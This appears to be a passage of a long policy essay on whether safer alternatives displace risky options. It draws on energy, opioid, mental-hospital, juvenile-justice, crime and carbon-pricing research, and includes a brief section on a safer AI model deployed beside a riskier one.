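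Energy has no judge to decide who gets which option, but the same thing can happen. A new dam or wind farm may lead power companies to burn less coal, or it may let everyone use more electricity. The sociologist Richard York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, tried to measure the balance with data on up to 132 countries from 1960 to 2009. In simplified form, his model is

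*F* = *b* × *N* + controls + country effect + year effect,

where *F* is a country's fossil energy use per person in a given year, and *N* is its use of all other energy per person, in the same units. The controls stand in for demand. In the simplest version they cover only GDP per person, entered in a way that allows for a curved relationship. The country effect absorbs whatever stays constant about a country, such as rivers suitable for dams, and the year effect absorbs whatever affects all countries at once, such as a jump in oil prices. The estimate therefore comes from changes within countries over time.

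The coefficient *b* is the displacement ratio with a minus sign. It is −1 if each unit of non-fossil energy displaces one unit of fossil energy, and 0 if non-fossil energy displaces no fossil energy. York found −0.128 for all energy. If a country at a given income adds 100 units of non-fossil energy per person, its fossil use is 12.8 units lower than it would have been, and its total energy use is 87.2 units higher. Displacing one unit of fossil energy therefore takes nearly eight units of non-fossil energy.

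| What York measured | Controls for demand | Coefficient | Non-fossil units per fossil unit displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy | GDP per person | −0.128 | 7.8 |
| All energy | GDP per person, urbanisation, manufacturing, age structure | −0.219 | 4.6 |
| Electricity only | GDP per person | −0.089 | 11.2 |
| Electricity only | GDP per person, urbanisation, manufacturing, age structure | −0.079 | 12.7 |

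The ratio did not differ significantly between decades or between richer and poorer countries. Among sources of electricity, nuclear power displaced the most, at about −0.22 with the simpler controls, compared with about −0.10 for hydropower. York suggests that dams displace less because countries also build them for irrigation, flood control and navigation. He attributes the generally low figures partly to existing infrastructure and the political power of the fossil fuel industry. He concludes that limiting fossil fuels directly, for example with a carbon tax, would probably work much better than just building alternatives.

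The main weakness is that a country with booming energy demand tends to build fossil and non-fossil sources at the same time. GDP captures only part of that demand, and the rest makes displacement look smaller than it is.

York later developed the wider point with the sociologist Shannon Elizabeth Bell in *Energy transitions or additions?* (2019). They argued that many of history's so-called energy transitions were energy additions. Oil overtook coal as the world's largest source of energy, for instance, but coal use kept growing. Warming depends on the amount of a fuel people burn, which can grow for decades while that fuel's share of energy use shrinks.

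### Later estimates and the case of solar and wind

Sikirica (2024), in *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, extended the data to 2021, covered 146 countries and looked only at electricity. Her model lets the displacement rate vary by country, whereas York fitted one rate to all of them. The average rate was −0.79, so about 1.27 units of alternative electricity displaced one unit from fossil fuels. York's estimate was more than eleven units. The two analyses address the same question over mostly the same years but differ about tenfold, which suggests that forecasters should not treat either figure as a constant.

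Sikirica also sorted countries by their place in world trade. The "core", which includes China, India and Brazil as well as the United States and Germany, had a coefficient of −0.38, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and she found no significant change there across decades. Clean electricity displaced more fossil electricity in the middle group, which includes Vietnam and Morocco. Sikirica gives this group's coefficient as −1.25, but in her table that number is the difference from the core, which would put the group at −1.63. At that rate, each unit of clean electricity would remove more than one and a half units of fossil electricity, so something else was probably reducing fossil use in those countries too.

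One objection to York's result is that nearly all the non-fossil energy in his data was hydropower or nuclear. Solar, wind and the other non-hydro renewables made up less than 4 percent. Their coefficient was close to zero, and York said he could not assess their potential with confidence. They have since become much cheaper, and a source that costs less than coal may displace it when an expensive one cannot.

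There is good evidence that solar and wind power replace coal and oil rather than add to them. Across 40 countries between 1985 and 2019, when solar and wind generation rose from year to year, coal and oil generation fell by about the same amount. When hydropower or natural gas generation rose, coal and oil generation fell by only about a third to a half as much.

However, year-to-year comparisons address a narrower question than York's. Total demand is nearly fixed in the short run, so power from a new wind farm has to replace power from some other plant. If cheap power gradually leads people to use more electricity, yearly changes will miss much of that increase. Most of the 40 countries were also rich, and electricity use in rich countries had largely stopped growing. Where use is still rising, new solar plants may prevent coal plants from being built without closing any. That counts as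 displacement compared with what would have happened without the solar plants, but emissions can still rise.

### What makes an alternative displace

Growth in demand is the clearest common factor. If total use is flat, a new option can grow only by replacing something else, but if total use is rising, the new option can gain users while the old one keeps all of its own.

Whether a safer alternative replaces the risky option also depends on how governments promote it. *How Much Does Increasing Non-Fossil Fuels in Electricity Generation Reduce Carbon Dioxide Emissions?* estimates that 1 percent more non-fossil electricity cuts emissions from power generation by only about a third of a percent in the long run, while a 1 percent shift in the fuel mix cuts them by about three quarters of a percent. One reason it gives is that subsidies for renewables stimulate demand for energy. Part of the gap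 is arithmetic, because the non-fossil share cannot rise without the fossil share falling. Policymakers can therefore require some displacement by setting a target for the share of clean power rather than for the number of wind farms.

The safer alternative may also replace something other than the risky option. Community sentences often replaced fines, which were even milder. In Germany, according to Sikirica, new renewable power mostly replaced nuclear plants that the country was retiring. In both cases, the risky option was largely unaffected.

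An alternative is most likely to displace the risky option when someone controls who gets the alternative or limits the risky option at the same time. The Swiss scheme controlled access by taking only people already bound for prison. Closing institutions and taxing carbon limit the risky option. The alternative also has to do the same job well enough that people don't go back. Electricity from a wind turbine is as good as electricity from coal while the wind blows, which helps explain why substitution is easier in power generation than in transport. A community sentence is a poor substitute for prison if it leads to prison for many of the people who receive it.

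### A safer AI model beside a riskier one

Courts and power grids obviously differ from software, so applying this to AI is an inference. But it gives some reason to doubt that making a safer model available would be enough to reduce use of a riskier one.

Demand for AI is still growing quickly, so a safer model would probably pick up many new uses while the riskier one kept most of its own. The safer model's popularity would then be weak evidence of displacement. The first people to switch would tend to be those who lose least by it, such as someone who wants help with a letter or a simple program. People who want the riskier model for its dangerous ability have the least reason to switch, and if most of the danger comes from a few of them, even a high displacement ratio could leave that danger almost unchanged. The safer model might also draw users away from something safer still, such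 as a narrow tool that does one task.

A company that hosts both models can much more easily make the safer one replace the riskier one, because it decides which model answers. When Anthropic's classifiers pass a flagged request from Fable to a weaker model, the arrangement resembles the Swiss scheme, since the substitute gets only requests that would otherwise have gone to the riskier system. Within the service, the substitute should displace the riskier model almost one for one, as long as users accept the weaker answer. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model. Its copies don't wear out as a coal plant does, so anyone who prefers it can keep using it, and a safer model replaces it only as individual users choose to switch.

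AI companies could also measure displacement better than criminologists or energy researchers have. A company could give a safer model to a randomly chosen group of customers a few months before the rest, then calculate the displacement ratio by comparing how much each group uses the riskier model. The company would miss any use of rival models, but it would know how much its customers would have used its own riskier model without the safer one.

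## What happens when the old option is removed before a replacement exists?

Removing the old option first might keep people from adding a safer alternative to what they already use instead of switching to it. Governments and companies have tried this with very different results, and researchers have followed enough of the cases to suggest why.

### A painkiller that people could no longer crush

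In 1996, the US company Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone. Each pill releases its dose over twelve hours, so it holds far more of the drug than an ordinary painkiller does. It can contain up to 80 milligrams, compared with at most 10 in a tablet of the older brand Percocet. Anyone who crushed the original pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. On August 5, 2010, Purdue stopped shipping the original without public notice. Four days later, it began shipping only a new version, which turns gummy when crushed.

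The new pill made misuse harder. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin in a national survey fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. But heroin deaths, which had been fairly steady for a decade, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people over the same years.

Governments changed many other opioid policies at about that time, so the timing alone proves little. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, used the differences between states. The new pill reached every state at once, but it should have mattered most where many people had been misusing the old one. In simplified form, their model is

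*H* = *δ* × *M* × *P* + controls + state effect + year effect,

where *H* is a state's heroin death rate in a given year, *M* is its rate of OxyContin misuse before the change, and *P* is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The state and year effects do the same job as the country and year effects in York's energy model. A positive *δ* means that heroin deaths rose more in the states with more earlier misuse.

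Before OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, heroin deaths had followed nearly the same path in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. In the year after the change, they began rising faster in the high-misuse states. For each percentage point by which the new pill cut OxyContin misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. If the same relationship held nationwide, it would explain as much as 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Total overdose deaths did not fall. OxyContin misuse predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not. Leaving out Florida, which was cracking down on clinics that handed out opioid prescriptions freely, made little difference to the results.

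In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) looked for the month when trends in oxycodone supply and heroin deaths changed. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted separate trends before and after it, then picked the month where the two differed most clearly. Shipments and prescriptions of oxycodone stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began climbing in September. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks had a significant downward break in trend in the third quarter of 2010, so a general change in prescribing is an unlikely cause.

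Evans and colleagues found no fall in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids for the country as a whole, and concluded that a heroin death had replaced each death the new pill prevented. Their comparison of states is more useful. They sorted states into four groups by heroin deaths and oxycodone shipments in 2008 and 2009. In three groups, combined deaths grew more slowly after the new pill came out in August 2010. In the fourth, where both measures were high, combined deaths grew slightly faster if anything. So the restriction seems to have helped where heroin was scarce but not where dealers already sold plenty of it. By 2010 they sold it in many places. The price of a pure gram fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012, and some Mexican suppliers took telephone orders and delivered in the suburbs.

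One-for-one replacement is the break-even point in the earlier calculation. A survey of people in addiction treatment, which both teams cite, gives a rough idea of how many users moved to the fallback. About a third of those who had used OxyContin said they had replaced it with other drugs, and only 3 percent had given up drugs. Of those who had replaced it, 70 percent had gone to heroin. Nearly two thirds of the people who had left OxyContin had therefore moved to heroin, so heroin would need to be only about one and a half times as harmful to cancel the benefit. But people in treatment are unusually heavy users. Among everyone who took painkillers recreationally between late 2010 and 2014, fewer than 1 percent had ever tried heroin, so a small minority of users was enough to cancel out the lives saved.

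Some researchers doubt that the pill was the main cause, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths rose slightly from 2007, but reply that this does not explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010.

The longer-run results are worse. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, again compared states with more and less misuse before the change. The states with more misuse later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, and from other illegal drugs such as cocaine, so total overdose deaths rose rather than just shifting from one drug to another. They argue that the new customers helped illegal markets grow, and that these markets then shifted to more dangerous products. This is less certain than the heroin result, because fentanyl reached some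 regions before others for reasons that may be unrelated to OxyContin. If their account is right, a break-even calculation made in 2011 would have been too optimistic, because it would have treated the harm of the fallback as fixed.

### A safer version for the wrong users

Purdue introduced a safer pill in the same week that it removed the old one, but the new pill was an alternative for patients who swallowed OxyContin to relieve pain. It didn't help people who were dependent on crushing the pill, which caused most of the harm that the redesign was meant to prevent. For them, the restriction came before an alternative. Many of them needed addiction treatment, and Alpert and colleagues note that governments had given treatment and prevention less attention and money than limits on supply. Congress provided $1 billion for such programmes in a law signed in 2016, six years after the new pill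 came out.

Even for patients, the benefit of crush-resistant pills is doubtful. *Abuse-deterrent formulations and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018* compares privately insured patients who started on crush-resistant opioids with patients on ordinary long-acting ones. In the first six weeks, patients on crush-resistant pills developed opioid use disorder at 0.58 times the rate of the others. That advantage later disappeared, and the sample included too few overdoses (18) to determine whether the pills prevented them. Canadian officials considered making such pills compulsory, but *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* explains that critics there doubted this would help much, because most of the country's opioid deaths did not involve crushing and injecting pills.

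Commercial motives may partly explain why the alternative served the wrong people. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, a study of industry documents, describes how Purdue returned to an old idea for a tamper-resistant pill after federal regulators became stricter about safety. A company in that position has good reason to keep its legitimate product on the market but much less reason to provide for people who misuse it.

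### How the United States emptied its mental hospitals

In 1955, state and county mental hospitals in the United States held 559,000 patients, many in miserable conditions. New antipsychotic drugs were making symptoms easier to control, and reformers believed that most patients could live outside hospitals with local support. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy proposed cutting the number of patients by at least half within ten or twenty years, and Congress passed a law to build community mental health centres. The term for this policy, deinstitutionalisation, properly covers both closing beds and building services.

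The states closed the beds faster than Kennedy had asked. The table's counts come from federal statistics cited in *Deinstitutionalization* (Mechanic and Rochefort, 1990).

| Year | Patients in state and county mental hospitals | Change over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 558,922 | |
| 1965 | 475,202 | −15% |
| 1975 | 193,436 | −59% |
| 1985 | 109,939 | −43% |

The decline continued after that. By 1998 the country had 21 occupied state hospital beds per 100,000 people, compared with 339 in 1955.

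The centres never caught up. By 1980 the federal government had funded a little over 700, about half of the 1,500 that planners thought the country needed. A book chapter, *Deinstitutionalization in the United States*, puts the original aim at 2,000 and traces much of the failure to the removal of federal money for staff wages from the 1963 bill. The American Medical Association, most of whose members were private doctors, had campaigned against this funding, and conservatives in the House of Representatives took it out. The law therefore covered only part of the cost of the buildings. Congress added staffing grants two years later, but in its third year a centre got only 30 percent of what it had received in its first.

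Many of the centres that did open neglected the most severely ill and took people with milder problems who would never have been in a state hospital. They also coordinated poorly with the hospitals whose patients they were supposed to receive.

Money also explains the speed of closure better than the drugs or the centres do. Patient numbers fell by less than 2 percent a year until 1965, although doctors had had the new drugs for a decade. In 1966 the federal government introduced Medicaid, a health programme for poor people, which paid at least half the cost of nursing-home care, so a state could save money by moving elderly patients out of its own hospitals. Disability benefits and public housing grew too, and patient numbers began falling by more than 8 percent a year. Mechanic and Rochefort report that the declines were related to Medicaid payments to nursing homes, but not to the arrival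 of the drugs or the activity of the centres. So many older patients did have somewhere to go, although a nursing home was not what the reformers had promised.

### Community care worked where people could get it

The alternative to hospital treatment was mostly sound. A review by Kiesler and Sibulkin, cited by Mechanic and Rochefort, found 14 experiments that compared the two, most of them randomized. Patients generally did better outside hospital, across many types of patient and treatment. *Some Perspectives on Deinstitutionalization* (2001) also concludes that most people with severe mental illness benefited where communities released patients, diverted new ones from admission and built services at the same time. Some people fared badly even in well-funded places.

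Some evidence also favours the much-criticised centres. *The effect of “failed” community mental health centers on non-white mortality* (2023) compares death rates across counties as centres opened between 1971 and 1981. A new centre reduced suicide by 8 percent and homicide by 14 percent among non-white residents. White residents' death rates hardly changed, probably because more of them could already get treatment elsewhere. If so, a replacement does the most good for people who have no other option, and a national average can understate how much it helps them.

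Brazil's results were more mixed. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, towns that opened community centres had more outpatient care and fewer long hospital stays, mainly among people with schizophrenia, but they also had more homicides. The American study measured the effect of adding a centre after many hospital beds had already gone. Brazil's reform changed hospital and community care at the same time, so some of the extra violence may have come from the loss of beds rather than the centres. Either way, opening the centres did not prevent all the harm from closing the beds.

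### Did the closures fill the streets and the prisons?

Critics of deinstitutionalisation say that many discharged patients became homeless or were incarcerated. Lain argues in *The Road to Hell Is Paved with Good Intentions* that severely ill people eventually returned to secure beds, this time in jails and prisons. *Some Perspectives on Deinstitutionalization* makes a similar case, citing the large number of mentally ill prisoners and their resemblance to the earlier long-stay hospital patients. It also admits that few good counts from before the closures exist for comparison.

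*Deinstitutionalised patients, homelessness and imprisonment* (Winkler, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) reported very different results from 23 studies that followed individual patients who left hospital after long stays. Fifteen of the studies found no homelessness. Of the 18 that recorded imprisonment, 11 found none, and the highest figure was 3 patients out of 73.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because they concern different patients. Patients who had spent ten or twenty years in hospital were often middle-aged or elderly and used to following instructions, and they tended to stay where officials placed them. The people who later caused alarm were mostly younger. They had become ill after the beds closed and had never had a long stay, so a study of discharged patients could not include them. Winkler and colleagues also found no usable studies of the earliest closures.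 The American patients in their review left hospital in 1980 or later, and in many countries patients may have left with better support than the first groups had. *Deinstitutionalisation imprisonment and homelessness*, a published reply, argued that the review should not have rejected studies of whole populations, and cited the very high rates of psychiatric admission among people shortly before imprisonment.

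Raphael and Stoll (2013), in *Assessing the Contribution of the Deinstitutionalization of the Mentally Ill to Growth*, used whole-population data to estimate how many people who would once have been kept in psychiatric hospitals were imprisoned instead. They found no shift from hospitals to prisons between 1950 and 1980, when most of the hospital beds closed. Between 1980 and 2000, they found a shift that accounted for 4 to 7 percent of the growth in US imprisonment, which is a small share but still a large number of mentally ill people.

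The evidence on homelessness is thinner. In the studies that Mechanic and Rochefort collected, a quarter to a half of homeless people had significant psychiatric symptoms, and between 11 and 33 percent said they had been in a psychiatric hospital. We can't tell from these figures who would have had a long-term bed under the old system. Mechanic and Rochefort think homelessness had several causes, including hospital closures and the loss of cheap housing.

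Cuts in the 1980s probably turned a patchy replacement into a failing one. Budget cuts left only two fifths of poor people with Medicaid, a review of disability benefits removed large numbers of mentally ill people from the rolls until courts reinstated many of them, and subsidised housing shrank. This explanation would also fit the dates Raphael and Stoll found. By then the states could not easily go back to hospital care, because decent places for everyone who needed them would have been far too expensive.

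### Closing reform schools to force alternatives into being

Massachusetts, which Cohen named as an exception to the growth of institutions, closed its reform schools expressly to make alternatives appear. Jerome Miller took charge of the state's Department of Youth Services in 1969 and at first tried to make the schools more humane, but many of the staff resisted. In his memoir, *Last One Over the Wall* (1991), Miller explains that he gave up on gradual reform because he decided that only closing the schools would last after he left. Commissioners serve for a few years and staff stay for whole careers, so the staff could wait for him to leave and then return to their old routines.

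Between 1970 and 1972 Jerome Miller, the Massachusetts youth services commissioner, closed the state's reform schools, including the Lyman School, which dated from the 1840s, before a replacement system was ready. In January 1972 a convoy of cars took around a hundred young people to the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. They spent about a month there with student volunteers while officials looked for places in group homes, foster families and day programmes. The state kept a small number of secure places for the most dangerous young people.

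Miller's rule was that the money spent on keeping a young person in a reform school should pay for wherever they went next, so his department bought places from private organisations, most of them non-profit. The change was messy. The state went on paying staff at schools that had no pupils, federal grants had to cover part of the cost of the new programmes, and providers often waited months for their money. But anyone who could offer a decent place now had a paying customer, which community mental health centres mostly lacked once their grants ran down.

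A team at Harvard Law School studied the results for several years. Its book, *Diversity in a Youth Correctional System* (Coates, Alden Miller and Ohlin, 1978), compared young people from the old system in 1968 with a group from 1974. Within a year, 66 percent of the 1968 group and 74 percent of the 1974 group had appeared in court again.

This was a disappointing result for a reform that had promised to do better than the schools. It may not mean that the reform increased crime, because courts had begun to keep minor offenders out of the department, which left it with harder cases. The Harvard team concluded that the reform had made no clear difference to reoffending across the state. But reoffending fell in the regions that had built the widest range of programmes, which suggests that a shortage of alternatives elsewhere was partly to blame for the poor result. Krisberg, Austin and Steele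 (1989), in *Unlocking Juvenile Corrections*, studied the network again when it was more than ten years old and found that only about half of the young people were back in court within a year.

So Massachusetts exposed its first groups of young people to an improvised system, and later groups got a better one. Whether this was worth it depends partly on how bad the schools were. Miller had found beatings and long spells of isolation there, and waiting would have meant more of both.

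Maryland had a worse outcome when it tried something similar, closing its Montrose Training School in 1988. *Deinstitutionalization of Juvenile Offenders* (Gottfredson and Barton, 1993) compared young people who had been held there with similar ones who came before the courts after it closed. The later group reoffended more. Gottfredson and Barton concluded that the available alternatives had been less effective than the institution. Closing a school may force officials to find an alternative, but it does not ensure that the alternative works well.

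### Crime often does not move elsewhere

Research on crime prevention shows that substitution isn't inevitable, though the opioid case can make it look that way. When a city puts better locks on a housing estate or cameras in a car park, sceptics expect offenders to switch to another place, time, target or kind of crime, which criminologists call displacement. Criminologists also look for the opposite, a diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls nearby as well, perhaps because offenders don't know where the new measures stop.

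Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations contained 574 tests for either displacement, in which crime moves elsewhere, or diffusion, in which the benefits spread beyond the target. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the tests and diffusion in 27 percent. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare them, the amount of crime that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) later reviewed police operations concentrated on small areas and found that crime fell in the target areas and that the surrounding streets, on average, improved slightly too.

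These results may understate displacement, because evaluators usually look for it nearby and in the same type of crime. They can miss a burglar who drives across town or turns to fraud. A large experiment in Bogotá also cast doubt on the encouraging average result. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to get more police patrols, better city services, both or neither. Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets, and total crime across the city fell by at most 2 or 3 percent. Homicide and rape appeared to fall overall, by about 5 percent. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who wants money can steal on another street, whereas much violence arises from a particular quarrel in a particular place.

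Purdue's new pill was a similar measure, in that it made one form of misuse harder and left everything else alone. It failed to reduce deaths because many of the people it stopped were addicted and could buy a close substitute. Most car thieves are not in that position, and when they find a car locked, they may not want another badly enough to look for one.

### What separates the better outcomes from the worse

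Whether people had a ready fallback explains the differences better than any other factor, and officials can often identify that fallback in advance. Evans and colleagues sorted the states using only figures from 2008 and 2009. With the same figures, an official in July 2010 could have identified the states where the new pill was most likely to fail and put treatment there first. Before closing mental hospitals, officials could likewise have asked where a young adult with schizophrenia would sleep if no ward would take him.

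Demand for the old option matters as much, and so does who it comes from. Someone addicted to opioids still wants them after the pill changes, and someone with a psychosis still needs care after the ward closes. Hardly any of the boys at the Lyman School wanted to be there. Judges and staff relied on the school, and their habits changed once it closed. This may be why closure worked better in Massachusetts than one would expect from the alternatives available in 1972.

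Whether a late replacement arrives and lasts depends on funding. The Massachusetts rule attached money to each young person, which somebody could earn by looking after them. The states that emptied their mental hospitals had no such rule, so nobody had to spend the savings from closed beds on patients. These states also moved much of the cost to federal programmes that Congress and the president could cut.

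Reversibility can count for or against closing something early. Miller wanted a closure that nobody could undo, and the state never went back to its large reform schools after he left in early 1973. That permanence hurt psychiatric patients, who had nothing to return to when their support collapsed in the 1980s. Purdue could in principle have brought back its old opioid pill at any point. But by the time anyone had measured the harm, people had learned to use heroin and dealers had found new customers, and bringing back the pill would not have reversed either change.

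## Which order builds political support for a restriction?

Jerome Miller closed the Massachusetts reform schools quickly because he expected their staff to outlast him. Most restrictions need broader support than he had, first from the legislators who pass them and then from later governments that could repeal them. The most direct research on building that support is in climate policy. The restriction is usually a carbon price, either a tax on carbon dioxide emissions or a limited supply of permits that polluters must hold. The alternative is clean energy, which governments promote with subsidies and mandates. Climate researchers often call the subsidies carrots and penalties such as carbon prices sticks.

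### Why subsidies might come first

Many economists think a carbon price is the cheapest way to cut emissions, but governments have often failed to introduce one. It imposes large costs on a few well-organised companies and spreads small benefits among everybody else, so the companies lobby hard against it and the public mostly doesn't lobby for it. "Winning coalitions for climate policy" (Meckling et al., *Science*, 2015) argues that governments should start by subsidising clean industries, because this creates companies and investors that would gain from a later carbon price and can lobby for it. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) adds that early support makes clean technology cheaper, so a later carbon price hurts people less because they can afford to switch.

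Germany, one of the main examples, began guaranteeing the owners of wind turbines and solar panels a fixed price for their power (a feed-in tariff) in 2000. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) explains that the policy deliberately favoured new manufacturers and investors because the big utilities were reluctant to change. Solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour at first, but its cost later fell close to that of fossil power, and the government raised its renewable electricity targets several times. In California, green businesses that had grown under earlier policies helped defend the state's climate legislation against a ballot initiative in 2010. This is Meckling's mechanism, in which companies campaign to keep a restriction that helps them.

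### Does the usual order show that subsidies led to carbon prices?

By 2013, 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions had some form of carbon pricing. E&E News reported that about two thirds of them had first adopted a feed-in tariff, a renewable portfolio standard (a rule requiring a set share of electricity to come from renewable sources) or both.

This pattern fits the theory but does not establish cause. The count covers only places that ended up with a carbon price. If two thirds of the places without one had also promoted renewables, we could not infer from the figure whether promoting renewables helps a carbon price pass. Texas, for example, adopted a renewable portfolio standard in 1999 and has never priced carbon. Voters who care about the climate may also demand both policies, and politicians usually pass the easier one first, whether or not it helps them pass the harder one.

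*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) divides climate policies into eight types and six sectors, then counts how many of the 48 combinations each country had used. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had used about 11 more combinations than countries that had not adopted one. In 12 of the 15 adopting countries studied, carbon pricing tended to come last. But the link between earlier policies and carbon pricing weakened after controlling for national characteristics, and the paper does not treat it as necessarily causal. It points out that planning a carbon price may also give a government a reason to subsidise clean technology beforehand.

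Linsenmeier and colleagues' sample has other limits. Five of the 15 countries got their carbon price from the same European Union scheme, so they are hardly independent cases. Because of poor data, the researchers also had to leave out Finland, Sweden and other countries that started taxing carbon around 1990, which may be the countries least likely to fit the pattern.

Under a stricter test proposed by Pahle and colleagues, a researcher should identify what blocked a tougher policy, show how an earlier policy weakened that obstacle, and show that the tougher policy followed as a result. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020) attempted something like this for two EU policies in *Starting low, reaching high?*, using documents and interviews with 19 experts. They concluded that earlier choices helped to tighten the policies later, though they could not fully isolate the causal effect of those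 choices.

The EU's emissions trading scheme suggests that a restriction can come first and still build support if the companies it covers can accept its early version. The scheme's first targets were modest, and companies got nearly all their permits free. Governments later sold permits to power companies instead of giving them away, and the overall limit tightened. In Australia, according to *Tenuous (in)stability?*, a conservative government similarly began with a voluntary scheme for large industrial emitters, which later became compulsory.

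### The Inflation Reduction Act as a test

The United States subsidized clean energy through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered tax incentives worth up to $730 billion over ten years, by one estimate. By the end of 2024, companies had invested $289 billion in building and equipping clean-technology factories. Latitude Media's *Here's where clean manufacturing dollars are getting spent post-IRA* reports that 77 percent of that money went to districts with Republican representatives. No Republican in Congress had voted for the law, so it was a good test of whether local benefits create support.

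Many observers expected the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies to build enough political support to survive. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 Republican representatives who might resist full repeal. A consultant quoted in Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden's climate strategy to the test* thought such resistance would protect most of the incentives. In July 2025 Congress repealed much of the law anyway. The New Republic reports that subsidies for leasing home solar ended immediately, incentives for buying electric cars ended within months, and wind and solar projects will lose their credits years early.

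The factories did not protect the law, although some parts survived. One reason may be that people can like a new factory without knowing which policy paid for it. A study described by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences found that half of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats thought green projects helped their local economy, but that President Joe Biden more often credited a different law, on infrastructure, when he spoke about such investments.

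Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, still favours subsidies first and wants Congress to restore the act in full. He argues that American growth depends unusually heavily on consumer spending, much of it on driving and other carbon-intensive activities, so a carbon price will meet fierce opposition until households have cleaner options. Three years may also have been too short for subsidies to build support. In the countries Linsenmeier and colleagues studied, the average gap between adopting other policies and adopting a carbon price ranged from about 5 to 18 years. But the theory becomes very hard to test if its supporters can explain every failure by a lack of time.

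An alternative can reduce support for a restriction. TABLE, a research platform on food systems, summarises survey experiments in which 70 percent of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option. When they could also choose to make renewable energy the default for households, which could opt out, only 55 percent supported the tax, either alone or alongside the new default. A repeat of the survey found a smaller fall, from 72 to 63 percent. The results suggest that an easy alternative may make a painful measure look unnecessary, but these participants were considering both policies at once, so the results don't show how voters respond after living with a subsidy for ten years.

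### How much harder does the later restriction become?

Even if subsidies win allies, they take time, and emissions continue in the meantime. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of that delay in the United States. It uses a computer model, GCAM-USA, that represents energy supply and demand in each state and finds the prices that balance them, in five-year steps. The paper compares the pathways in the table, whose dates come from Peng's 2026 talk, *Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization*. The last column shows the 2050 carbon price needed to reach the same cumulative emissions, with the price under an immediate penalty set to 100.

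| Pathway | Subsidies | Carbon price in force | Carbon price in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | None | 2025–2050 | 100 |
| Subsidies, then an early penalty | 2020–2030 | 2035–2050 | 111 |
| Subsidies, then a late penalty | 2020–2040 | 2045–2050 | Up to 140 |
| Interrupted subsidies, then a late penalty | 2020, then 2030–2040 | 2045–2050 | 167 |
| Subsidies only | 2020–2050 | None | None, and deep cuts not reached |

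The figure of 111 applies when the penalty-only pathway cuts emissions by 80 percent by 2050, and the increase is smaller for easier targets. Subsidies cut emissions quickly. Peng reports in *What About Emissions?* that steady subsidies cut energy-system emissions by 32 percent between 2015 and 2030, and interrupted ones by 24 percent. But they left oil and gas use high because they made clean energy cheaper without making fossil fuels more expensive. This fits York's finding that clean energy often adds to fossil energy more than it displaces it. Later policy had to make up for the extra emissions, so Luo and colleagues concluded that starting with subsidies still requires later penalties of similar size.

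Clark's university press article, *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition*, suggests that consistent incentives can cut emissions 80 percent by mid-century. Peng is less optimistic, saying that subsidies alone do not achieve deep cuts by then in the main scenarios.

The result weakens the case that subsidies will make a strict penalty unnecessary, but it does not refute Meckling, who is one of the co-authors. A given carbon price hurts household budgets less when electric cars are cheap, so voters may accept in 2035 what they would have rejected in 2025. The model doesn't predict whether they will, because the researchers chose the date of each policy themselves, and Peng lists modelling the politics as future work. If ten years of subsidies are what gets a carbon price through Congress, a final price 11 percent higher looks like a good bargain,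 but the country ends up on the subsidies-only pathway if Congress never passes one.

### Capture, lock-in and the green paradox

Companies that depend on subsidies have a stronger interest in keeping them than in penalising their rivals. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner warn that such companies may collect far more public money than they need, and that a government may lock in a poor technology because its makers have become influential. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) notes that subsidies also cost more as they succeed. In Germany, the charge on electricity bills that paid for renewables rose from about €36 to €53 per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2013, which caused a public outcry. The government moved towards auctions to control costs. By 2016 it had also fully or partly exempted more than 2,100 companies from the charge, and these companies used about a quarter of the country's electricity.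 Pahle and colleagues suggest ending support for a technology once it matures, for example through an expiry date in the original law.

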